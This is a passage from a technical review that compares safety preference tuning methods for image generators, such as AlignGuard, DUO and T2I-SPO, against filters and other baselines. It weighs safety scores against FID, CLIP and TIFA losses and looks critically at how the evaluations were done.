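| Co-Merge, 50 prompts | 0.08 | 70.48 | 33.34 | 0.18 |
| Rank 2 | 0.08 | 68.68 | 32.87 | 0.65 |
| Main model | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 | 1.20 |
| Rank 8 | 0.03 | 73.42 | 31.91 | 1.61 |
| Rank 16 | 0.03 | 77.67 | 30.99 | 2.53 |

By these measures, most of the safety gain came with little loss of image quality or prompt following. Model Soups achieved 84 percent of the main model's reduction in IP with 10 percent of its drop in CLIP score, and its FID was only 0.06 worse than the base model's. Merging with 10 prompts brought IP down to 0.08 and lowered the CLIP score by another 0.05 points.

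Going from 10 prompts to the main model's 100 lowered CLIP score by 1.03 points, far more than the previous step did, and lowered IP by only 0.01. A developer willing to accept an IP of 0.08 could therefore have avoided about 86 percent of the main model's CLIP loss by stopping at 10 prompts.

Rank 8 lowered IP further, to 0.03, less than half the main model's, but CLIP score fell another 0.41 points and FID rose by 2.46. Rank 8 dominates rank 16, which was no safer to two decimal places and was worse on both other measures.

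Liu and colleagues say that rank 4 balances safety and quality well, and that Co-Merge is robust to the number of prompts. The second claim holds for IP, which changed by only 0.01, but not for CLIP score. They don't report results for a rank-8 model merged with 10 prompts. If using fewer prompts preserved CLIP score at rank 8 too, that model might be very safe with little measured loss.

The 1.02 drop in CLIP score between 50 and 100 prompts is suspicious. Co-Merge picks each neuron by counting which LoRA wins most often, and these counts should settle as prompts are added, so the biggest changes should come between 10 and 50 prompts. The score changed by only 0.01 in that range. The main model may have come from a different training run, or its sample of prompts may have produced an unlucky merge.

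CLIP score may also understate how much prompt following the 10-prompt version loses. In Yousaf and colleagues' results for other safety methods, TIFA falls by 2 to 5 points for each CLIP point lost. At that rate, a CLIP loss of 0.17 would mean a TIFA loss of less than one point. This is only a guess, since the CLIP scales differ and nobody has published TIFA scores for the variants in the table.

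### Which gaps could be noise

Liu and colleagues give no error bars, though chance can affect the scores. A finished model's score depends partly on the particular images it generates for a test, and a second training run with the same settings can produce a different model.

Across the 400 prompts that Sun and colleagues used, CLIP scores for the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If scores on COCO captions vary as much, chance would typically shift the difference between two averages over 3,000 captions by about 0.13 points. The 10-prompt version's loss of 0.17 points could easily be chance, but chance could not explain the 1.03-point gap between that version and the main model.

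Liu and colleagues measured IP on 8,000 test prompts. With one image per prompt, the difference between two IPs near 0.07 would typically vary by about 0.004 by chance. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because scores of 0.074 and 0.076 would appear as 0.07 and 0.08. The main model may be slightly safer than the 10-prompt version or practically the same.

Variation between training runs is harder to judge. The results for $\beta$ suggest that this variation, or the effect of some unreported change in the set-up, could be large.

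| β | IP | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.16 | 73.07 | 32.61 |
| 5,000 | 0.16 | 71.72 | 32.98 |
| 6,000 | 0.21 | 70.46 | 32.98 |

On these three measures, $\beta = 5000$ dominates $\beta = 4000$. Raising $\beta$ to 6000 improves FID but makes the model less safe, as expected. The main model also uses $\beta = 5000$, but its IP is 0.07, less than half the 0.16 in this table, and its CLIP score is 0.66 points lower. Something other than $\beta$ must differ, so these three results do not belong on the same curve as the others.

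One possibility is that the $\beta$ runs used a single LoRA trained on all seven categories, without merging. Liu and colleagues report an average IP of 0.16 for such a model, but that average is doubtful because the seven category scores behind it range from 0.16 to 0.22, with a mean of about 0.20. Another possibility is that results vary a great deal between training runs with the same settings, as the erratic results from the smaller training sets suggest.

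If runs do vary by that much, neighbouring points on AlignGuard's curve can't be ranked reliably. The overall decline from rank 2 to rank 16 would be harder to attribute to chance, because CLIP score falls and FID rises at every step. Training each version three or four times would show whether the differences are larger than the variation between runs, and each LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes only about two hours to train.

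### DUO's sharp bend

Park and colleagues deliberately traced a trade-off curve by training DUO with $\beta$ at 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and plotting safety against preservation for each model. They measured safety by the defence success rate, the share of attacks that fail to produce an unsafe image. For preservation, they used one minus LPIPS, which shows how closely the tuned model's pictures resemble the base model's when both start from the same noise.

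For nudity, the curve bends sharply. Lowering $\beta$ at first improves the defence with little change to other images. Past the bend, lowering it further hardly improves the defence and quickly makes those images less like the base model's. Park and colleagues recommend $\beta = 500$ against attackers who can only write prompts, and 250 against those who have the model's weights. Near these settings, DUO stopped almost 90 percent of the attacks.

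DUO's trade-off curve stayed much the same across four random seeds. This is the best evidence so far that a trade-off curve for safety preference tuning can be reproduced, though it doesn't cover AlignGuard.

Unlike FID and CLIP score, the preservation measure, LPIPS, counts any change as a loss, even if a kitchen just has a different but equally good table. It may exaggerate the damage past the bend in the curve. At $\beta = 500$ and 250, DUO's FID after nudity tuning was almost the same as the base model's.

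The safety measure can also make strongly tuned models look better than they are. When Park and colleagues attacked DUO using its weights, it often produced completely corrupted images. A detector finds no nudity in a corrupted image, so the defence counts as successful. A corrupted image may be acceptable when the user is an attacker, but it doesn't mean the model has learned to draw a safe alternative.

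The curve may not isolate the effect of $\beta$ either. Park and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion each time they raised $\beta$, because a larger $\beta$ makes the loss steeper at the start. But they trained with Adam, which already adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. The correction was probably unnecessary, so the training steps at $\beta = 100$ may have been about twenty times as large as those at $\beta = 2{,}000$. Some of the drift at low $\beta$ could come from those larger steps. For Stable Diffusion 3, they kept the learning rate constant, which makes a cleaner test.

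A newer paper, *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested Diffusion-DPO on fast generators that need only a few denoising steps. Raising $\beta$ from 100 to 1,000, which weakens the tuning, cut the defence rate from 93 percent to 7 percent, while CLIP score rose only from 0.310 to 0.313. The strongly tuned model was therefore much safer with almost no loss in CLIP score. The weakly tuned model had hardly become safer, so its good CLIP score is not evidence that a model can be made safe without losing prompt following.

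The best setting for one kind of model may also fail on another. The same work argues that the error in predicted noise, which Diffusion-DPO relies on, does not reflect how these fast generators make an image. It replaces that error with the difference between the model's predictions of the finished image at neighbouring noise levels.

### Combining safety and quality into one number

With a combined score, the choice is automatic once someone has decided how much quality a gain in safety is worth. A trade-off curve leaves that decision to the reader. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), which tunes CLIP and is included here only for comparison, takes the more open approach. It reports that, across several sets of loss weights, safety rose as FID and CLIP score got worse, and that stronger settings degraded the images more noticeably. It therefore uses a compromise setting.

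Many combined scores use the harmonic mean, which for two numbers $S$ and $P$ is

$$H = \frac{2}{1/S + 1/P}$$

The combined score is low whenever either the safety score or the image quality score is low, so perfect safety can't make up for terrible images. The result still depends on what counts as a low score on each measure.

AlignGuard's variants make a good test. Here, $S$ is $1 - \text{IP}$. $P$ could be the tuned model's CLIP score divided by the base model's. Alternatively, if we treat a loss of 3 CLIP points as unacceptable, $P$ could be $1 - d/3$, where $d$ is the number of points lost. The 3-point limit is arbitrary, but so is the assumption in the first option that a CLIP score of zero marks the bottom of the useful range.

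| Version | IP | CLIP loss | Score using share of base CLIP | Score using 3-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.923 | 0.907 |
| Co-Merge, 10 prompts | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.956 | 0.932 |
| Main model | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.947 | 0.729 |
| Rank 8 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 0.961 | 0.627 |
| Rank 16 | 0.03 | 2.53 | 0.947 | 0.270 |

Both columns use the same models and measurements. Under the first option, rank 8 is the best version and rank 16 is level with the main model, even though rank 16 loses twice as much CLIP score. Under the second option, the 10-prompt version is best and rank 16 is by far the worst.

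#### UAScore

Ruan and colleagues' T2I-SPO paper includes a combined measure called UAScore. On the sexual prompts in I2P, AlignGuard scores 0.651 and T2I-SPO scores 0.757. The safety half of the score is nearly saturated, so most of the 0.106 gap must come from the other half.

That gap was measured on unsafe prompts, so it is not a difference in alignment tax. T2I-SPO may well produce better substitutes for unsafe pictures than AlignGuard, but measuring what either model lost on ordinary requests requires benign prompts.

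#### SPQR

*SPQR* combines four scores, for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. It covers concept erasure and related methods, with no preference-tuned model among them, so its rankings are only a comparison. The four parts work as follows:

- Safety, $S$, is one minus the share of images from harmful prompts that classifiers flag.
- Prompt adherence, $P$, is the model's CLIP score divided by that of the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.
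- Quality, $Q$, rescales FID so that the best method in the comparison scores near 1 and the worst near 0.
- Robustness, $R$, depends on how much more harmful the model becomes after someone fine-tunes it on harmless images.

The combined score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R}$$

Including robustness is an advance, since people often fine-tune open models for their own purposes and can accidentally undo the safety training. But averaging all four parts of the score can hide a basic difference between two models, which is how often they produce harmful images. After fine-tuning on artistic and medical images, UCE scores 0.915 overall and STEREO, another erasure method, scores 0.908. Before that fine-tuning, classifiers flagged 7.4 percent of UCE's images from harmful prompts and only 0.8 percent of STEREO's. UCE scores higher overall because it is slightly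 better on the other three parts.

The robustness score also magnifies small changes. Its formula is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the rise in the percentage of harmful images. FMN, an erasure method, scores only 0.149 after fine-tuning on COCO, which drags its combined score down to 0.392. By this formula, 0.149 corresponds to a rise of just 1.7 percentage points.

The printed formula can't be quite right, though. It gives 0.5 to a model whose safety doesn't change. SalUn, another method, starts with 0.2 percent harmful images, so it could improve by at most 0.2 points and score at most about 0.55. Its published scores are 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after fine-tuning with a small LoRA. A missing factor of 2 in the formula would explain the perfect score, and FMN's result would then mean a rise of about 2.5 points. With either formula, a small increase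 in harmful images has a large effect on the total.

The prompt adherence part of the score has the opposite problem, because large losses barely lower it. AdvUnlearn's TIFA score fell more than eight times as much as RECE's in Yousaf and colleagues' tests, yet AdvUnlearn gets 0.953 for prompt adherence and RECE gets 0.973. Even the badly damaged EraseDiff gets 0.593.

*SPQR* tests whether its ranking depends on the details of its formula. Across nine variants with different weights, scales and robustness settings, the rank correlation with the original stayed at 0.964 or higher, and the top three methods never changed. However, every variant still used CLIP score for prompt following and FID for quality, and changing the weights can't recover information those measures miss. *SPQR* recommends reading the total alongside its four parts. Replacing CLIP score with TIFA would make the prompt-following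 part much more informative.

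## Whether the baselines are strong enough

Liu and colleagues report that AlignGuard beats the older safety methods they tested, and Ruan and colleagues report that T2I-SPO beats AlignGuard. The value of these rankings depends on how well the researchers set up the losing methods. AlignGuard still leads the older methods in a rough comparison at equal safety, although the older methods were tested in conditions that didn't suit them. The more serious gaps are that few studies compare safety tuning with a plain filter or a rewritten prompt, none of the main studies includes a control model, and most of the evidence comes from generators released in 2022 and 2023.

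### What a fair comparison needs

Two safety methods should be compared when they make a model equally safe, because the one that changes the model less will usually preserve more of its image quality and prompt following. Both should use the same training examples, so that the result doesn't just reflect a better dataset. Testers should put as much effort into finding good settings for the rival method as for their own. They should also include the simplest alternatives, such as filtering the finished pictures. If a filter blocks as much unsafe content with less harm to image quality and prompt following, a company that runs its own servers has little reason to tune the model.

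Comparisons at equal safety have to cover the same kinds of harm, because a method that removes only nudity can look much less damaging to the generator than one that covers seven categories. SAGE, a text-encoder method by Yousaf and colleagues, illustrates this, although it isn't preference tuning because it uses no preference pairs. After training against sexual content alone, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a CLIP score of 26.4, compared with 26.5 for the base model. When the researchers added 8,931 prompt pairs about violence and illegal activities and tested the method on the nearly identical version 1.5, the score was 24.9, again compared with 26.5.

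### Seven names against 15,690 pairs

Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard with three older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. SLD steers the model away from unwanted words during generation, ESD fine-tunes the model to remove a named concept, and UCE calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula. All three take words as input. AlignGuard trained on 15,690 pairs of prompts with their images, while the older methods received seven category names, such as "violence" and "illegal activities".

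Liu and colleagues first gave the baseline methods all 723 concepts behind AlignGuard's training data. The table shows the results of both attempts and of three versions of AlignGuard that differ only in how they merge the seven LoRAs. IP is measured on the test prompts from AlignGuard's own dataset, and the other scores on harmless COCO captions.

| Method | IP (lower is safer) | FID | CLIP score | CLIP loss |
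|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 | |
| UCE, 7 names | 0.33 | 72.01 | 32.01 | 1.51 |
| AlignGuard, Git Re-Basin merge | 0.30 | 69.98 | 33.40 | 0.12 |
| SLD, 723 concepts | 0.28 | 72.48 | 32.49 | 1.03 |
| SLD, 7 names | 0.27 | 71.45 | 32.24 | 1.28 |
| ESD, 7 names | 0.22 | 72.98 | 29.61 | 3.91 |
| AlignGuard, Model Soups merge | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 | 0.12 |
| ESD, 723 concepts | 0.10 | 117.29 | 19.01 | 14.51 |
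| AlignGuard, main version | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 | 1.20 |
| UCE, 723 concepts | 0.02 | 245.36 | 3.06 | 30.46 |

ESD and UCE stopped producing usable pictures when given 723 concepts. Liu and colleagues call using the category names "the fairest" setup because it let the baselines train successfully. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that they gave the baselines too little data, since more data made two of the three far worse. But they overstate the problem in their main paper by saying that all the baselines collapsed. SLD stayed stable, and its CLIP score with 723 concepts was slightly higher than AlignGuard's, though it was much less safe.

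Still, the rivals' developers had neither setup in mind. ESD and UCE remove named things, and "illegal activities" has no particular look. At the other extreme, 723 concepts is about seven times as many as earlier methods could handle, by Liu and colleagues' own account. They don't report the obvious test between the two, which is to give each rival the 50 or 100 most visual concepts, such as blood, guns and nakedness. They did try a ready-made version of ESD that removes nudity, and it reached an IP of only 0.48. But most of the test prompts concern other kinds of harm, so we can learn little about ESD from that result.

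The weaker versions of AlignGuard allow a rough comparison at equal safety. With the Git Re-Basin merge, AlignGuard was about as safe as SLD and UCE, but it lost only 0.12 points of CLIP score while they lost between 1.03 and 1.51. With the Model Soups merge, it was safer than every rival that still worked, with the same small loss. AlignGuard therefore looks better at equal safety than in the headline result, though the rivals might have done better with other settings.

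SLD's results depend on its strength setting, which varies between papers. Liu and colleagues ran it at medium strength, as did Yousaf and colleagues in their main tests, but Hu and colleagues ran it at maximum when they compared it with SafeText. In Yousaf and colleagues' results, the medium setting lowered CLIP score by about 1.0 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a stronger one lowered it by 1.85 on version 1.5. Raising the strength makes SLD safer but its pictures worse, so the choice of setting can affect how it compares with other methods.

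Equal training data is also possible, because some methods can learn from AlignGuard's prompt pairs. *GEM* (2026), a study of concept erasure, describes a family of methods in which the edited model learns to respond to an unsafe prompt as the original model responds to a harmless one. With AlignGuard's unsafe prompts $c_u$ and harmless rewrites $c_s$, the loss could be

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_u) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c_s)\|^2 + \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_s) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c_s)\|^2$$

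The first term makes the unsafe prompt behave like its rewrite, and the second keeps the rewrite behaving as before. This loss doesn't depend on a gap between two errors, so it can't fall while the model gets worse at both images. If a method trained this way matched AlignGuard's safety with a smaller drop in image quality and prompt following, the preference objective itself would be responsible for part of AlignGuard's drop. Liu and colleagues don't include such a method.

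### The DUO rerun

DUO is the competing method most similar to AlignGuard, since both learn from safety pairs. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main comparison, saying that it can't train on several categories at once. In their supplement, they used DUO's published code to train one model against sexual content and another against violence.

| Model | IP, sexual prompts in I2P | IP, violent prompts in I2P | FID | CLIP score |
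|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.41 | 0.25 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| DUO, nudity | 0.39 | 0.16 | 69.96 | 33.38 |
| DUO, violence | 0.26 | 0.16 | 76.87 | 31.29 |
| AlignGuard | 0.11 | 0.06 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

AlignGuard beats the violence model on every measure here. The nudity model is harder to interpret because it hardly changed the IP on sexual prompts, although Park and colleagues found that DUO stopped almost 90 percent of nudity attacks at their recommended settings. Even the violence model reduced IP on sexual prompts more than the nudity model did.

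A poor choice of settings could explain this, and Liu and colleagues don't say which $\beta$ they used. Their measure of IP might also be responsible. One of its two classifiers detects inappropriate content in general, so it could still flag a suggestive scene after DUO has added clothes to the people in it. Checking the nudity detector's results separately would distinguish these explanations.

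The nudity model lost only 0.14 points of CLIP score, which agrees with the small loss that Park and colleagues reported. But we would expect a small loss if the rerun barely made the model safer. Liu and colleagues could also have tried a combined DUO model for nudity and violence, since Park and colleagues had already combined four LoRAs for different aspects of violence.

### When AlignGuard is the baseline

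Other researchers now use AlignGuard as a baseline, but its results vary widely between laboratories. On I2P's sexual prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an IP of 0.11, and Ruan and colleagues measured a similar 10.53 percent. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which used its own unsafe prompts, reports very different results.

| Tested in | Base model | IP, base | IP, AlignGuard | Change in CLIP score |
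|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.07 | −1.20 |
| *Personalized Safety Alignment* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.505 | 0.430 | −0.15 |
| Liu and colleagues | SDXL | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.93 |
| *Personalized Safety Alignment* | SDXL | 0.580 | 0.465 | +0.09 |

The base models started at similar levels of IP, yet AlignGuard removed most of the unsafe images in one set of tests and few in those of *Personalized Safety Alignment*, where the CLIP scores also barely moved. The prompts in *Personalized Safety Alignment* may be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why harmless images changed less too. Weakly tuned copies of AlignGuard would explain both. In that case, AlignGuard was too easy to beat on safety, and its small loss on harmless captions can't be used to judge the original method.

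Yousaf and colleagues tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with prompts that other researchers had designed to get nudity past safety measures. On average, 36.5 percent of the prompts in their five tests succeeded. Liu and colleagues had found IPs of only 0.07 to 0.12 under four kinds of attack on version 1.5. The two groups agree closely on SneakyPrompt, with 8.9 percent and 0.09, so Yousaf and colleagues' other four tests must average about 43 percent. Liu and colleagues' attacks were probably easier to resist because they were built from the test prompts of the group's own dataset, which resemble AlignGuard's training prompts.

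SAGE let through 12.2 percent in the same tests, and its TIFA score for following harmless prompts was almost the same as AlignGuard's, 75.7 against 75.9. SAGE looks like the better method on these tests, which count only nudity, because AlignGuard would need stronger tuning to become as safe, and that would probably lower its TIFA score further. But Yousaf and colleagues' standard version of SAGE trains only on sexual content, while AlignGuard also has to cover six other categories.

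### Filters

Ruan and colleagues' T2I-SPO paper includes a much simpler baseline, the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. On I2P's sexual prompts, the filter had an IP of 9.99 percent and an average PickScore of 19.05, while AlignGuard had 10.53 percent and 18.82. The difference in safety is negligible, since chance would typically move the difference between two such rates by about 0.6 points even with one image for each of I2P's 4,703 prompts. By PickScore's formula, the 0.23 gap in PickScore means people would choose the filtered model's picture over AlignGuard's about 56 percent of the time.

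A filter that requires no tuning of the generator therefore did as well as AlignGuard on these prompts. But the averages don't show that the filter returns either the base model's ordinary picture or a black square, while AlignGuard is meant to draw a safe alternative. All the prompts were unsafe, so the comparison doesn't show how either method affects harmless requests.

A filter leaves the base model's pictures unchanged when it lets them through, so on harmless requests the only loss comes from pictures it blocks by mistake. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 79.1 on the TIFA test and lost 3.2 points under AlignGuard's tuning. If a blocked picture fails every question in the test, a filter would have to block about 4 percent of harmless pictures to lower the score as much. The two classifiers that Liu and colleagues used to measure IP flagged 6 percent of pictures made from COCO captions, so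 using them as a filter could lower the score more than AlignGuard does. Reporting how often Stable Diffusion's own filter blocks TIFA pictures would settle whether that filter or the tuning lowers the score more.

The filter probably also works best on sexual prompts. *SafeGuider* (2025), which presents a rival prompt-based defence, tested Stable Diffusion's filter on other kinds of unsafe content, and in several of those tests the filter removed none of it.

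The comparison with a filter matters less for openly released models, because users can remove the filter. But a filter is a serious alternative to safety tuning for a company that runs the model on its own servers. Such a company can also use both, and Liu and colleagues recommend that companies hosting a model combine AlignGuard with other safeguards.

### Negative prompts and rewritten prompts

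A negative prompt is a second piece of text that tells the program what to avoid. Image generators normally make two predictions at each step, one with the user's prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference between them. A negative prompt $n$ takes the place of the empty one:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, n) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, n)\big)$$

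The number $w$, often 7.5, sets the strength. If $n$ is "nudity, blood", each step moves the picture toward the prompt and away from those words. This method requires no training, but it also changes the pictures made from harmless prompts unless the program limits when it applies.

SLD is a more elaborate version of the idea, and its results suggest that steering weakens prompt following while adding little safety. In Yousaf and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SLD lowered the average success rate of unsafe prompts only from 67.6 to 59.8 percent. TIFA fell by 2.4 points, three-quarters of the drop with AlignGuard on version 2.1.

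Researchers disagree about whether adding a negative prompt to a safety-tuned model makes it safer. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) tuned the text encoder and found that negative prompts and SLD made the model safer still. But Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that adding negative prompts to fine-tuned models often helped only slightly or made them less safe. This is likely because a model trained to forget "nudity" no longer connects the word with naked bodies, so putting it in a negative prompt doesn't steer the model away from them. Shin and colleagues got better results by replacing the words with vectors fitted to the unwanted concept.

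Other defences, such as *PromptGuard* (2025) and *PromptSafe* (2025), attach learned vectors to the user's prompt and leave the generator unchanged. *PromptSafe* reports that 2.36 percent of its images were unsafe, compared with 6.22 percent for PromptGuard and 11.07 percent for UCE. PromptSafe's CLIP score on harmless prompts was 26.30, only 0.26 below that of Stable Diffusion 1.4. These results come from its developers' own tests and use a forgiving measure, but preference tuning should still have to match them. A TIFA test of PromptSafe and AlignGuard on the same base model would show whether it does.

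Rewriting the prompt in plain words is simpler still, and AlignGuard's developers already used a language model to write the harmless prompts in their training pairs. A company could have such a model rewrite each unsafe prompt and leave harmless ones unchanged. The base model would then draw the kind of picture that AlignGuard learns to prefer, without any tuning. Liu and colleagues don't report how safe this would be. Any loss in image quality or prompt following would depend on how often the language model rewrote harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues' experience with rewording suggests that those rewrites could badly distort what users asked for.

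### Control models and repeated training

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled experiment in *No Safe Dose*, though they studied the data a generator first learns from rather than preference tuning. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images, from none to 9.6 percent, and kept everything else the same. They then made 10,000 pictures with each model and checked them with four safety classifiers. A second training run with a different random seed reproduced the main results to within 0.4 percentage points.

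Filtering the training data did not measurably worsen FID, CLIP score or ImageReward, but its safety benefit was limited. The model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6 percent of the test prompts, compared with 26.4 percent for the model with the most unsafe training data. Filtering could be a useful first step before safety tuning, but only for developers who train a generator from scratch.

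When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the cleanest model on a small set of safe photographs, its share of unsafe pictures rose by 8.7 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore make a model less safe, so the safety training in AlignGuard may achieve more than a comparison with the base model shows. A control model would help measure the benefit of safety training as well as its cost.

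Fine-tuning a control model for AlignGuard, for just as long but on the safe images alone, would take little compute. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three runs of AlignGuard and three of the control would take about 84 hours on a single graphics card. The same experiment on SDXL, which takes nine times as long to tune, would take about 756 hours, or a month on one card. That is still a modest amount of computing for a well-funded laboratory.

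Yousaf and colleagues used the same random seed to test every model, which makes the pictures easier to compare but doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. AlignGuard might score differently if it were trained again. Park and colleagues' four training runs for DUO remain the best check of this variation in safety preference tuning.

### Newer generators

Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 openly available generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Newer models therefore have more to unlearn, but most studies of how unlearning harms image quality and prompt following still use the old ones.

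Part of the reason is technical. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 learn by mixing an image $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x$, and predicting the direction $x - \epsilon$ instead of the noise. They also process text and image together, whereas older models add the text through separate cross-attention layers. *ForceForget* (2026) removes concepts with a small module in those cross-attention layers, and the module would have to be redesigned to work on FLUX. Because computing power was limited, the paper tested SDXL instead.

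Results for safety preference tuning on FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Qwen-Image are hard to find. The developers of these models don't seem to publish scores on benign prompts from before and after their own safety training. DUO's tests on Stable Diffusion 3 come closest, but they rely on an FID that improved for no clear reason. The rest of the evidence comes from related methods and is useful only for comparison.

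*FlowErase-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to remove nudity from FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX. For each prompt, the model generates several pictures, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. On unsafe prompts, the score combines a nudity detector's output with the CLIP similarity between the picture and a harmless version of the prompt. On harmless prompts, it combines CLIP similarity with a penalty for differing from a reference picture. The table shows the results on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

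| Model | Exposed body parts detected | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell, base | 602 | 21.98 | 31.33 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell, tuned | 53 | 21.27 | 32.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, base | 743 | 34.86 | 33.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, tuned | 29 | 56.38 | 28.35 |

On FLUX, both scores for harmless COCO captions improved. The CLIP score was almost certain to improve, because the reward includes CLIP similarity and some of the harmless training prompts came from COCO. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained with the same reward and prompt sources, and its score still fell by 4.76 points. *FlowErase-RL* suggests that the older model gets worse results because it is smaller. Alternatively, the settings may have suited FLUX better, since the method was designed for that type of model.

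The small degradation on FLUX may also depend on removing only one concept. *FlowErase-RL* removed everyday objects in separate tests on 10,000 captions. Average FID was 46.09 when one object was removed, close to the base model's 43.55, but rose to 75.07 when ten were removed. AlignGuard's training covers 723 concepts.

Results for Stable Diffusion 3 give less reason to think that newer models lose less. *SPQR* measures prompt adherence on a scale where the untuned Stable Diffusion 3 scores 1. After concept erasure with UCE, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.975, a loss of 2.5 percent, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.977. The older model's untuned CLIP score is no higher than Stable Diffusion 3's, so it lost at most 2.3 percent, which is no more than the newer model lost.

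*GEM* reports stronger removal on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 than the previous best method, with less damage to benign prompts. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) made Janus, a model that builds pictures from tokens, safer. It used CLIP score and TIFA to check how well pictures matched harmless COCO prompts, and describes the match as nearly preserved.

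Preference tuning itself doesn't have to harm a recent generator. Fu and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, on 186,000 ordinary preference pairs with no safety component. With their method, all five automatic scores rose, as did scores on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. Safety studies on FLUX therefore also need a control model tuned without safety pairs, because gains from the training itself could hide a loss caused by those pairs.

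### A shared protocol

Many of these problems arise because each lab runs its rivals' methods differently. The eval-unlearn library of Mansi and colleagues avoids this by running its twelve safety methods through the same program, nearly all on the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It measures ordinary image generation and how often unsafe prompts succeed, with and without deliberate attacks. A public leaderboard records every setting, so readers can see whether a rival method was run at medium or maximum strength.

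By default, each method uses the settings from its original paper. This avoids weakening the baselines through careless tuning, but it leaves them at different levels of safety, so a method with a high TIFA score may do little to make images safer. Researchers could fix this by running each method at several strengths and comparing the resulting curves of TIFA score against safety. None of the twelve methods uses preference tuning, an image filter or a prompt rewriter.

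The library can also test any compatible model that a user supplies, without extra code. Researchers could therefore add both DUO and a version of AlignGuard for Stable Diffusion 1.4, along with a control model for each, and get TIFA scores for all of them under the same conditions. Support for recent generators such as FLUX will take longer, because Mansi and colleagues plan to add Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL next, both of which are older.
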